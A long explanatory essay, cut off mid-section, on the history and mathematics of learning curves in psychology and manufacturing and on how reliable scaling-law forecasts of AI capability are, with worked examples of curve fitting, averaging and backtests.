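# Learning curves before scaling laws, and how far to trust scaling-law forecasts

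## What a learning curve is and what a scaling-law forecast claims

A learning curve is a graph of performance against the amount of practice, output, data or computation that produced it. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first ones in 1885, from experiments on memorising meaningless syllables. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright found a similar pattern in the labour needed to build aircraft, and by the late 1950s researchers were drawing learning curves for machines. The newest kind of learning curve is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's loss (a measure of its error) from its number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and the amount of data and computing power used to train it.

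People usually fit such curves to make predictions. A factory manager wants to know next year's costs, and an AI developer wants to know what a training run a hundred times larger would yield. Both have to extrapolate, which means using a fitted curve beyond the range of its data. AI forecasters go much further, combining scaling laws with other trends to estimate when AI will reach a capability milestone, which is a stated level of ability such as finishing a month of a programmer's work unaided.

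### What goes on the horizontal axis

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines a learning curve in machine learning as the expected error on unseen cases, plotted against the number n of training examples. "Expected" means averaged over many possible training sets of the same size, because the error from a single set can be far from the average. Researchers with only one pool of data approximate this average by training on random subsets of increasing size and testing on the examples left out.

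Most older learning curves measure performance on a task the learner repeats, rather than on a new one. Ebbinghaus counted how many repetitions a person needed to recite longer and longer lists, and then tested the person on those same lists. Later psychologists put the number of repetitions on the horizontal axis. Wright used cumulative output, the number of aircraft built so far, and found that each doubling of it cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. Viering and Loog use the term "training curve" for a similar curve in neural-network research, which tracks error during a single training run as the network passes over the same data repeatedly. Many practitioners call that a learning curve too, which causes some confusion.

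Scaling laws relate error to model size, data or computing power, which are not independent of one another. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) uses the common rule of thumb that the number of operations in a training run is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training examples. A chart of error against computing power therefore depends on how that power is divided between a larger model and more data.

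The horizontal axis can also be calendar time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used a chart that plots the losses of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates. Those dates are a proxy for everything that changed between releases, including budgets, chips, algorithms and data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the same chart but wanted it redrawn with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the effect of bigger budgets from that of better methods.

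Novikov points out that calling a learning curve "exponential" or "power-law" is meaningless unless you say what is on the horizontal axis. When a network's training problem is mathematically well-behaved, its error can fall exponentially with the number of training steps, while the error on unseen cases usually falls as a power law in the number of examples.

### The formulas and their shapes

A power law is a curve of the form

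error = a·n^(−b).

The multiplier a sets the level, and the exponent b sets how fast the error falls. Each doubling of n cuts the error by the same fraction. With b = 0.3, a doubling removes about 19% of the error, so halving the error takes roughly ten times as much data. With b = 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as much. Taking logarithms gives log(error) = log(a) − b·log(n), so a power law is a straight line with slope −b on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications.

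A pure power law heads towards zero error, which is seldom realistic. Some photographs are too blurred for anyone to classify, and a given type of model may be unable to represent the right answer however many examples it sees. The usual remedy is a floor c, the error that remains however much n grows:

error = c + a·n^(−b).

This curve looks almost straight on two logarithmic axes while the error is far above c, then bends and levels off. Subtracting c from every point would make the whole curve straight, but c is one of the unknowns.

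An exponential curve has the form

error = a·e^(−bn),

with or without a floor added. Here each further unit of n, and not each doubling, removes the same fraction of what is left to learn. It is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. With both axes logarithmic it bends downwards more and more steeply. Viering and Loog list fourteen formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves and conclude that no single one suits every case.

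Saturation is a flattening of the curve near a floor or near the top of the measuring scale, as when a model already answers almost every question on a test correctly. A regime change is a change in slope, level or form that the earlier data did not show. Two methods have crossing curves when the one that is worse with little data is better with a lot of data, which can't be seen by comparing them at only one sample size.

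The shape of a learning curve also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Suppose error follows a power law in computing power, with exponent −b, and computing power grows by a constant factor g every year. After t years the error is its starting value times g^(−bt), so it falls exponentially with time. With b = 0.3 and fourfold annual growth, the error falls by 34% a year. This exponential decline lasts only as long as computing power keeps growing by the same factor each year.

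### Loss

A loss is a penalty for a wrong or poor prediction, averaged over many predictions. In the simplest version, a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, so the average is the error rate.

Language models need a finer measure, because they give a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Raschka illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave "chocolate" 90%, 0.7 if it gave 50%, and 2.3 if it gave 10%. The average penalty over a long stretch of unseen text is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, the same uncertainty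 as choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, since people do not always finish a sentence the same way. For language models, this floor is called irreducible loss.

Pretraining loss is this quantity measured after the first and most general stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress at this task is key to understanding progress in AI as a whole, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he proposes pretraining loss as a common yardstick for developers. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward to write code or solve science problems. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure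 of Intelligence* that losses are also hard to compare across model families, partly because developers split text into tokens differently.

### The steps from inputs to a date

A forecast that a milestone will arrive in a given year, such as 2030, usually starts from the growth of inputs. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the computation used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Extending this trend assumes that investment, chip production and electricity supply will keep up, which scaling laws don't predict.

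Next the forecaster converts inputs into loss, the only step that a scaling law strictly covers. Developers train a series of small pilot models, fit the floor, multiplier and exponent, and use the fitted curve to predict the loss of the large model they plan to build. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the exponent matters more the further the target is from the pilot runs, measured in multiples of their size, and that having to estimate the floor adds to the uncertainty. A new training method or a different mix of data can also change the curve itself, in which case the pilot fit no longer applies to the model being built.

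A forecaster must then convert predicted loss into test scores. Two models with the same loss can score quite differently. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Test scores also have a ceiling, and according to the 2026 review of forecasting, models have reached it within months on many tests meant to last for years.

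Test scores do not directly measure ability at real work. The evaluation organisation METR examined code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs graded by automatic tests. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The time horizon is one attempt to tie scores more closely to work. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. A METR researcher who favours the measure made forecasts of software ability for 2026 and, only a month later, called them "much too conservative" in the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

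The forecaster gets the date last, by working back from the required ability to the required test score, loss and inputs, and then estimating the year in which those inputs should be available. Each step is a separate extrapolation with its own data. A scaling law that predicts loss well does not support the assumed growth rate of inputs or the assumed link between loss and test scores, so a forecaster can be right about a future model's loss and still be years off about what it can do.

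Some forecasters skip the intermediate links and extend a capability score directly over calendar time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, finds that leading models gained 0.55 units a year, and extends the trend to a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. It calls this forecast naive and notes that slower growth in computing power could slow the trend, while AI's own contribution to research could speed it up. This method avoids the errors of fitting each link, but it assumes that the underlying factors, from chip budgets to training methods, will keep producing the same combined yearly gain. Checking the links one at a time is difficult because the records are poor. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence, found few systems with records of both resources and capabilities, and benchmarks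 whose scale changed between versions.

### Two curves through the same data

Even a single step can go wrong when the fit is excellent. Take two invented learning curves for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories:

Curve A: error = 4·n^(−0.3)

Curve B: error = 0.02 + 4.68·n^(−0.3286)

Curve A is a pure power law. Curve B has an error floor of 2% and a slightly larger exponent. Suppose a team has measured the error at training-set sizes from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and wants to know how far it would fall with more data.

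| Training examples | Error on curve A | Error on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| 10,000 | 25.2% | 24.7% |
| 100,000 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 1 million | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| 10 million | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 100 million | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Within the measured range, the curves differ by at most about 2% of the error, which is half a percentage point near 10,000 examples. A test set of 10,000 cases measures an error of 25% with a standard error of about 0.4 points, so sampling noise could easily hide the gap. If the milestone is an error of 3%, curve A reaches it at about 12 million examples and curve B at about 134 million, eleven times as many. If the milestone is 2%, curve A reaches it at about 47 million examples and curve B never does.

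If n grew fourfold each year, A would reach 3% about 3.5 years after the team's last measurement, and B after about 5.2 years. With sixfold growth, they would take about 2.7 and 4.0 years. Both formulas and both growth rates are defensible on the data, but the predicted date varies by two and a half years depending on which are used. Under one of the formulas, the 2% milestone is never reached.

A close fit therefore doesn't establish where a milestone lies. The floor makes up only 4% of B's error at 1,000 examples and 16% at 100,000, but 46% at 10 million, so the data provide little information about the quantity that matters most to the forecast. Real fits have the same weakness. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared scaling laws fitted to independent samples of 128 small training runs each. The fitted laws agreed well near the data but diverged beyond it, and their estimates of the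 floor "varied wildly". There may not even be a single best fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that when several sets of parameters match the data equally well, the fitting software determines which set the researcher gets.

The natural safeguard is a backtest, which fits a curve to early data only and scores its predictions on later data. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) reports a test of this kind on larger, held-out training runs, in which a formula with a floor did better than one without. But a backtest can only check predictions up to the largest run anyone has done. A and B would come out level in a backtest at 100,000 examples. At a million examples they differ by 0.7 points, which is enough to distinguish them fairly reliably with a test set of 10,000 cases, but the team would have to collect ten times as much data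 to see that difference.

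## Practice curves in psychology, 1885 to 2018

Ebbinghaus was the only subject of his own experiments. On the first day, he needed about 16.5 readings of a 12-syllable list before he could recite it without a mistake. When he relearned the list on the following days, he needed about 11, then 7.5, 5, 3 and 2.5. On most days the count was around two thirds of the previous day's, so the curve is close to an exponential. His 1885 book is better known for its curve of how quickly he forgot.

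This was one man's progress on one simple task. Later psychologists wanted to know whether harder skills improve as smoothly, and whether a single formula fits them all.

### The telegraphers' plateau

The American psychologists William Lowe Bryan and Noble Harter tested telegraphy students every week and published their learning curves in 1897 and 1899. A student's speed at sending Morse code rose quickly and then levelled off. Speed at receiving it rose more slowly, stopped improving for weeks on a "plateau", and then began to rise again. Bryan and Harter proposed that a telegrapher first learns to hear letters, then whole words, then phrases. Novikov summarises their idea as the learner reorganising the skill during the plateau, even though speed does not improve.

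A curve fitted during those weeks would have underestimated the student's limit. *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications* (Roessingh and Hilburn, 2000), a report from the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, lists such "false asymptotes" among the typical features of learning curves for complex skills.

Later studies of Morse learners mostly failed to find the plateau, so in 1958 the psychologist Fred Keller, who had worked on Morse training for the US Army, called it a "phantom plateau". Novikov notes that a plateau can also be an artefact of averaging different curves, over learners or over skills. The counting interval also affects whether plateaus appear. In an example from Roessingh and Hilburn, counting a telegrapher's correct signals in two-hour blocks over ten hours of training gives only five points, which may rise steadily. Five-minute blocks give 120 points,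 probably with dips, peaks and plateaus.

Bryan and Harter's plateau lasted for weeks and appeared in individual students' curves, so neither the counting interval nor averaging over learners explains it very well. Averaging over skills might explain it, because receiving a message combines skills with letters, words and phrases. The evidence shows only that some learners stall and then start improving again, and that not everyone has to go through a plateau.

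### One law for all practice

In 1926 George Snoddy had people trace a star-shaped path that they could see only in a mirror. He plotted their scores against the number of trials on two logarithmic axes and got roughly a straight line, as a power law would produce.

The most famous example is Edward Crossman's 1959 study of women who operated cigar-making machines, from beginners to veterans who had made around ten million cigars. The time per cigar fell along a power law for about two years, or some three million cigars, then levelled off near the machine's minimum cycle time, so the machine set the floor. A forecaster with only the first two years of data would have seen little sign of this floor, but could have predicted it from the machine's specifications. Crossman's graph compared different workers at different stages rather than following one worker for years, which makes it a group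 curve.

Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom gathered these and many other data sets in 1981, including reading inverted text, scanning a display for targets, playing solitaire, and responding to any of 1,023 patterns of lights. They proposed that one law covers them all:

time per trial = c + a·(n + n₀)^(−b)

Here n is the number of trials so far, c is the floor, and n₀ is the learner's practice before the measurements began. The simpler version leaves out c and n₀. Newell and Rosenbloom thought that learners speed up by storing larger and larger patterns, or chunks, that they can handle in one step. They called the power law an approximation because their data deviated from it systematically, but the fits were remarkably good for psychology. According to Roessingh and Hilburn, the law usually explained 90% to 100% of the variance. By 1992 the psychologist Gordon Logan was writing that every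 serious theory of learning should account for the law.

Roessingh and Hilburn doubt that the fits were as good as they looked. They think Newell and Rosenbloom took logarithms of the times and trial numbers and fitted a straight line, which treats errors unevenly. If the line predicts 50 seconds for a trial, a time of 75 seconds lies 0.18 above it in base-10 logarithms and a time of 25 seconds lies 0.30 below it, although both are off by 25 seconds. Slow trials therefore count for less in the fit, and a high percentage of variance explained in logarithms does not guarantee accurate predictions in seconds.

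They also object to exponents above 0.5, such as the 0.81 that Newell and Rosenbloom estimated for a visual search task. With an exponent that high and no floor on the time per trial, the number of trials a learner completes per minute would rise faster and faster, which they consider implausible. This objection is weaker because a learner who speeds up fits more practice into each minute, so gains that shrink from trial to trial can still grow from minute to minute. Any floor on the time per trial would also eventually end the acceleration.

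### How averaging produces a power law

A more serious problem is that a group's average curve may not show how any individual learns. William Estes had already warned psychologists in 1956 against inferring the shape of individual learning from group curves. In the extreme case, each of a hundred learners goes from knowing nothing to perfect performance in a single trial, but on a different trial. The average then rises smoothly, even though no individual's performance does. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) cites conditioning experiments in which individual animals' curves did have abrupt steps.

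Averaging can also turn one smooth curve into another. Suppose that every learner follows an exponential curve with no floor, so that a learner with rate r has error e^(−rn) after n units of practice. Rates differ from person to person. Let them follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with shape k and scale s. The share of learners near rate r is then proportional to

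r^(k−1)·e^(−r/s),

and dividing by Γ(k)·s^k makes the shares add up to one. (Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.) The mean rate is k·s.

To get the group's average error, multiply each learner's error by the share of learners with that rate, and add up over all rates:

average error = ∫ e^(−rn) · r^(k−1)·e^(−r/s) dr / (Γ(k)·s^k), with r running from 0 to infinity.

The two exponentials combine into e^(−r(n + 1/s)). A standard result is that the integral of r^(k−1)·e^(−rq) equals Γ(k)/q^k. Setting q = n + 1/s, the Γ(k) cancels and leaves

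average error = 1 / (s^k·(n + 1/s)^k) = (1 + s·n)^(−k).

This is exactly a power law with exponent k. It is Newell and Rosenbloom's formula with a floor of zero and n₀ = 1/s. They interpret n₀ as earlier practice, but here nobody has practised before, and n₀ comes only from the spread of learning rates.

This happens because fast learners soon have few errors left, so slow learners make a growing share of the remaining errors. The average therefore falls at a slower and slower relative rate, even though each individual keeps removing the same fraction of their own errors.

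The case k = 1 and s = 1 shows how far apart the curves can get. The average error is then 1/(1 + n), while the median learner has a rate of 0.693 and halves the error with every unit of practice. The last column averages just ten learners, with rates at the 5th, 15th, 25th and so on up to the 95th percentile of the same distribution.

| Practice n | Median learner | Average of a very large group | Average of ten learners |
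|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 24.9% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| 31 | under 0.001% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| 63 | under 0.001% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

After 15 units of practice, the slowest tenth of the large group makes 81% of the group's errors. The ten learners follow the power law closely until about that point, then drop below it because none of them is slow enough to keep the average up. After that, their average is almost exactly one tenth of the slowest learner's curve, which is an exponential.

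*Power laws of learning and forgetting* sets out this mathematics and shows that only the gamma distribution gives an exact power law at every n. If rates are instead spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or follow the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, the average soon approaches a power law with exponent 1. Groups with very different spreads of learning rates can therefore have nearly the same average curve. The average stays exactly exponential only if everyone learns at the same rate.

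The paper also reports simulations in which each artificial learner followed a noise-free exponential curve over 20 learning episodes. With k = 1 and s = 1, a power law fitted the group average better than an exponential once the group had more than a few members. The same argument applies to forgetting. A survey of more than 200 forgetting studies, most of which averaged over people, found that (1 + t)^(−1) fitted best, where t is the time since learning. This is the same function as the average in the table above, with time in place of practice.

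### The curves of individual learners

In a 2000 paper called *The Power Law Repealed*, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and D. J. K. Mewhort tested whether averaging, which could produce the power law of practice, had actually done so. They collected 40 data sets from 24 experiments, with 7,910 learning series from 475 people, and fitted both power and exponential curves to each series separately. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set. Averaging the series shifted the comparison towards the power law, as expected from the mathematics. They therefore objected to fitting averages at all, whatever the curve-fitting technique. They proposed that the law of practice was either the exponential or a hybrid of the two formulas, which they named APEX.

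A surgical training study, *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, gives an example of the same distortion. Participants repeated a hand-eye coordination task 69 times. A single exponential best fitted most individual curves, but each group's average curve needed the sum of a fast and a slow exponential. Someone who saw only the group curves might have concluded that people learn this task by two processes.

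The 2000 result is strong evidence against a power law for individuals, but even one person's data can involve averaging. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* points out that a student's score on a vocabulary test is an average over words, some of which are easier to learn than others. If the student learns each word exponentially, at rates that vary as in the derivation above, the student's own curve will be a power law. Power laws can also have other sources, such as tasks with a long tail of rare situations.

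Donner and Hardy then found something that neither side's formula included. Their data came from Lumosity, an online brain-training program whose maker employed Hardy. They took the first 500 scores from everyone who had completed one of four exercises at least 500 times, which gave them 25,280 learning curves from 22,460 people. The exercises tested processing speed, short-term memory, attention and verbal fluency.

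Scores averaged over people followed a single power law almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance a curve accounts for) above 0.99 for all four exercises. The individual curves looked different. Donner and Hardy allowed each one to consist of several power laws, joined end to end at the best-fitting points, with at least 50 scores in each piece and a penalty for extra pieces to avoid fitting noise. Two or three pieces were most common. After correcting for measurement noise and the number of adjustable parameters, the pieces explained 90.7% of the variance, compared with 86.0% for one power law per person.

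The first piece lasted a median of about 125 exercises, or two to three months. At 78% of the joins the score dropped at first, but in more than 80% of cases the new piece rose above the continuation of the old one within 50 exercises. Donner and Hardy interpreted this as a change of strategy, in which the learner gives up a familiar method for one that is clumsier at first but better in the end.

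This data set also provides the closest thing to evidence against the exponential camp, but it does not settle the question. Piecewise simple power laws explained 90.57% of the variance and piecewise exponentials 90.43%, so allowing the curve to break mattered far more than the choice of formula between breaks. Donner and Hardy did not try APEX, because it would have taken too much computing. They also converted the scores to a bell-shaped scale before fitting, which can change a curve's form. For example, Novikov shows that an exponential curve of times becomes S-shaped if you plot speed instead.

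The number of breaks in any one curve is uncertain. When Donner and Hardy tested their procedure on simulated curves with a known number of pieces, it got the number wrong in 56% of them. It also found false breaks in 18% of the curves that had none. Such errors seem unlikely to explain the regular dip and recovery, though, and Donner and Hardy compared the joins with shuffled data to rule out an artefact of the fitting. A more basic limitation is that they never observed anyone's strategy. They concede that forgetting could explain the dips, but not the gains that follow.

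In 1998 Peter Delaney and colleagues, whom Donner and Hardy cite as forerunners, reanalysed experiments that did record strategies. Participants solved the same arithmetic problems repeatedly, and before each attempt they pressed a button to show whether they would calculate the answer or recall it from memory. In the group averages, a single power law fit about as well as separate power laws for calculating and recalling. For individual participants, the separate power laws fit better in every comparison. People rarely switched strategies just once, and on average they went back and forth between two and three times per problem.

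The same researchers looked at one man who had practised mental multiplication for more than 600 sessions. After session 500, his trainers taught him a better method for some of the problems. He was slower than his old trend at first, then faster. When they plotted the new times against his total number of sessions, the line was so steep that by session 1,000 he would have multiplied a five-digit number by two digits as quickly as by one, which is hardly believable. The slope became ordinary when they instead counted practice from the day he learned the new method, so the steep trend came from the choice of horizontal axis.

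A slump can have causes other than a change of method. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed people's times on a simple assembly task over a relatively long period and found slow swings around the power law, which it calls "only a first approximation". It traced one slump to a mismatch between the worker's skill level and surroundings. A forecaster who looks only at the times can't tell such a slump from the dip before a breakthrough.

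Nathan Evans, working with Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, revised the exponential law in *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018). Both older formulas assume that learners improve fastest at the very start. The revised version allows for a delay, so that progress can be slow, then fast, then slow again. Their statistical method pooled information across people while keeping the distortion from averaging small, and it accounted for the greater ease with which a more flexible formula fits data. The delayed exponential performed best in a clear majority of the kinds of task they examined.

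### Forecasting one learner and forecasting a group

The Dutch laboratory was interested in practice curves because it wanted flight simulators that adjust the training to each pilot, which requires estimating how good the pilot will be at the end of the course. A formula that explained over 90% of the variance seemed ideal for this.

Roessingh tried it on 36 male undergraduates who played Space Fortress, a computer game designed for research on training. One trial meant destroying the fortress once. The students each practiced for 16 hours over 12 days, but some spent part of that time on simplified versions, so their time on the full game ranged from 2.5 to 16 hours. Roessingh and Hilburn fitted the full formula, with all four parameters free, to each student's trial times, then used it to calculate how many trials the student should have completed in the time played. The formula gave too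 many trials for all 36 students, by 16.8% on average, and the error seemed larger for those who had played longer.

This is weaker evidence against the power law than it seems, partly because the fit used all of each student's trials and so was not a forecast from early data. The size of the error is also odd. In a least-squares fit with a free floor, the errors above and below the curve cancel out, so the fitted times should add up to the student's actual total, and the fit should almost automatically give the right number of trials. An overshoot of 17% suggests that the software often stopped short of the best fit. Roessingh and Hilburn report that it had trouble converging, and they leave open whether the fault lay in the law or in their procedure. They did establish that the method was not reliable enough for an automatic training device.

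Donner and Hardy came closer to a real backtest by measuring, on a random sample of 1,000 curves, how well each model predicted later scores from earlier ones. Allowing for breaks reduced the prediction error by about 4.5% compared with a single power law, using two standard rules for choosing the number of pieces. Their own stricter rule was too slow to test this way. The gain is modest because a model with breaks can detect that a learner has already moved to a new curve and discard the outdated scores, but it cannot predict when the next change will come. The median first piece is about 125 exercises long, so a forecast for exercise 500 made at exercise 100 will often cross at least one break.

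A curve fitted to one learner's data therefore mostly forecasts what will happen if the learner keeps doing the same thing. The choice of formula adds uncertainty. If Evans and colleagues are right about the delay, a forecast made during the slow start will also tend to be too pessimistic.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals, as long as their members change at different times. One person's dip then coincides with another's gain, and the sum is smooth. The changes no longer offset each other when something affects everyone at once, such as a new method that a school teaches to all its students in the same week. Crossman's cigar makers reached a shared limit, which was plainly visible in the group curve.

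The average also depends on who is in the group. If a training school removes its slowest students, the long tail of its average curve shrinks even though nobody learns faster. Even in a fixed group, the power law lasts only while there are slower learners left to dominate the average error once the faster ones have learned. When fitted to the ten learners in the table up to n = 7, the large-group formula matches very well over that range but overestimates their average error at n = 63 by a factor of four.

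Using one kind of curve to forecast the other is riskier still. In the large group from the table, the average error reaches 1% at n = 99, but more than 95% of the learners have reached that level by then, and the median learner needs only about 7 units. Using the median learner's curve to forecast the group's average error would give a figure under 1% at n = 7, but the actual average is 12.5%. Averaged benchmark scores for AI models raise the same difficulty, with test questions in place of learners.

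## Production curves and cost forecasts, from 1936

A factory's learning curve tracks a group of people, and practice accounts for only part of the gains. Workers get faster, but engineers also simplify parts, managers rearrange the assembly line and suppliers lower their prices. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, preferred the name "progress curve" because nobody knew how much of the improvement came from the workers' learning.

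Companies and governments kept cost records for decades, so researchers can backtest thousands of forecasts.

### Wright's law

Wright began studying aircraft costs in 1922 and published his result in 1936. The equal fractional cut with every doubling makes average labour a power law in cumulative output n, now known as Wright's law:

labour per aircraft = a·n^(−b),

where a is the labour for the first aircraft. Each doubling of n multiplies the labour by 2^(−b), so the cut per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). For a cut of 20%, 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, which gives b = −log(0.8)/log(2) = 0.32.

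Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour and the learning rate is 20%. After ten doublings, aircraft number 1,024 takes 100,000 × 0.8^10, or about 10,700 hours. With a learning rate of 15% it would take 19,700 hours, and with 25% it would take 5,600. An error of five percentage points in the learning rate therefore changes the answer by nearly a factor of two. Each doubling also requires more additional aircraft than the last, from one for the first doubling to 512 for the tenth.

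Early studies usually estimated that costs fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues think this figure almost certainly reflects which products those studies happened to cover. In their own data, the exponents imply cost reductions of 5% per doubling for wind turbines and 44% for transistors.

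Wright's curve gives the average labour over all aircraft built so far. J. R. Crawford, who worked with data from the Second World War, applied the same formula to the labour for each individual aircraft. If Wright's average after n aircraft is a·n^(−b), the total is a·n^(1−b), and the latest aircraft takes about (1 − b) times the average. With b = 0.32, an average of 10,700 hours means about 7,300 for the newest aircraft. An average over a thousand aircraft also barely changes when the last few take longer than expected, so it can hide a recent change of trend.

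Wright's formula is still in use. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to components of future fusion plants, such as magnets and lasers.

### The first forecasting tests

The US Air Force commissioned studies from the research organisation RAND to forecast what aircraft would cost before it ordered them. *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production* (Alchian, 1963), completed for RAND by 1949, analysed production records for airframes, which are aircraft without their engines and equipment. According to Colasuonno's summary, curves averaged over the whole industry, or over one type such as bombers, mispredicted the labour for the first thousand aircraft by 25% on average. Curves fitted to one manufacturer's past performance still missed by 22%, so most of the error did not come from using the wrong factory's curve. Alchian saw no sign that labour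 per aircraft would stop falling, but he could not rule out that it would at much larger outputs.

The margin of error has hardly changed since. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022) quotes an error of about 25% in either direction when analysts use early batches to predict later ones, even under optimal conditions. It attributes this mainly to the shape of the curve, which is often not straight on logarithmic axes.

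Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, had already made this case. A factory's total labour is the sum of its departments' labour, so if each department follows a power law with a different exponent, the total can't follow one. A 1952 study by Werner Hirsch found that each doubling of output cut machining labour by 12.9% and assembly labour by 24.6%. If a product starts with equal amounts of both, the first doubling cuts total labour by 19%, but the tenth cuts it by only 15%, because by then machining makes up 81% of what remains. A power law fitted to the first two points would predict 12.5% of the original labour after ten doublings, when the true figure would be 15.5%. In the same way, slow learners come to account for most of a group's average error.

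Asher's fighter data followed a straight line up to about 300 aircraft. Extending a line from aircraft 100 to aircraft 1,000, which is more than three doublings, could produce an error of more than 25%. The error was negligible when the line was extended from aircraft 600 to aircraft 1,000, which is less than one doubling.

Asher also suggested that so many wartime curves had looked straight because the industry was switching from small batches to mass production, and each new method lowered the floor before the curve had time to flatten. If he was right, the curves would stay straight only as long as new methods kept arriving, and their past straightness was no guarantee of that.

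Some suspected that the curve was partly self-fulfilling, since managers used it to set schedules that workers had little reason to beat. Asher thought this effect was weaker than people supposed, because the actual curves bent even where managers had planned for a straight line.

In 1966 Nicholas Baloff reported a sharper failure in factories where machines set the pace. In 20 of his 28 cases, productivity rose steadily during a start-up phase and levelled off at a distinct point. In the other eight it was still rising when the data ended. His formula described the rise but could not predict when the plateau would come or how high it would be. Colasuonno suggested, without evidence from any particular factory, that managers might cause such plateaus themselves. Each doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the last, so the return on an engineer's time shrinks until the engineer is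 more useful on another problem. A forecaster would see little sign of that decision in earlier production data.

### Forgetting

Under Wright's law, labour per aircraft can never rise, because cumulative output never falls. The best-known counterexample is Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. In a study published in 2000, the economist Lanier Benkard found that labour per aircraft fell at first but rose again after Lockheed sharply cut production in the 1970s. He attributed the rise to organisational forgetting, the loss of know-how as experienced workers leave or change jobs. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next.

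A simple way to include forgetting is to replace cumulative output with a stock of experience E that leaks. If the factory builds q aircraft a month and loses a fraction d of its experience each month, then

E next month = (1 − d)·E + q.

The stock of experience, E, stops growing when the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, at E = q/d, where q is monthly output and d is the share of experience lost each month. Suppose d is 4% and the factory builds four aircraft a month. E then settles at 100. If production drops to one a month, E falls towards 25, getting halfway there in 17 months. The full fall would undo two doublings of experience, so with a learning rate of 20%, labour per aircraft eventually rises by 56%, even though cumulative output keeps growing.

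In this model, even a factory that never slows down reaches a floor, which faster production would lower. Novikov derives a similar limit for learners in general. If w is the chance of mastering a situation and u the chance of forgetting it, the share of situations mastered levels off at w/(w + u). An observed floor may therefore reflect the pace of practice more than the best performance possible.

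Wartime production gives mixed evidence on forgetting. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, cite a study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in which productivity stopped growing once production slowed. But they found that this result did not generalise to their wider data. They describe an armoured car whose output peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, while the labour per car continued to fall. These wartime slowdowns were short compared with Lockheed's, which may partly explain the mixed evidence.

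### Backtests on many technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues studied whole industries rather than single factories. They collected costs and output for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They then backtested six formulas, using all the data available up to each forecast date. Wright's law did best, followed closely by a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant fraction each year regardless of output.

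Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A formula that combined time with cumulative output fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

They also used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels. For 2020 they expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range of 3 to 12, and for 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Forecasting ten years further ahead widened the range from a factor of two on either side of the estimate to a factor of about five.

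Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. An ordinary trend line assumes that after an unusually expensive year the cost will return to the line. They assumed instead that each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so that shocks are permanent. This is a random walk with drift. With y as the logarithm of cost,

y this year = y last year + μ + a random shock,

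where the drift μ is the average yearly change and the shocks have standard deviation K. To forecast τ years ahead, start from the latest value of y and add τ times the estimated drift.

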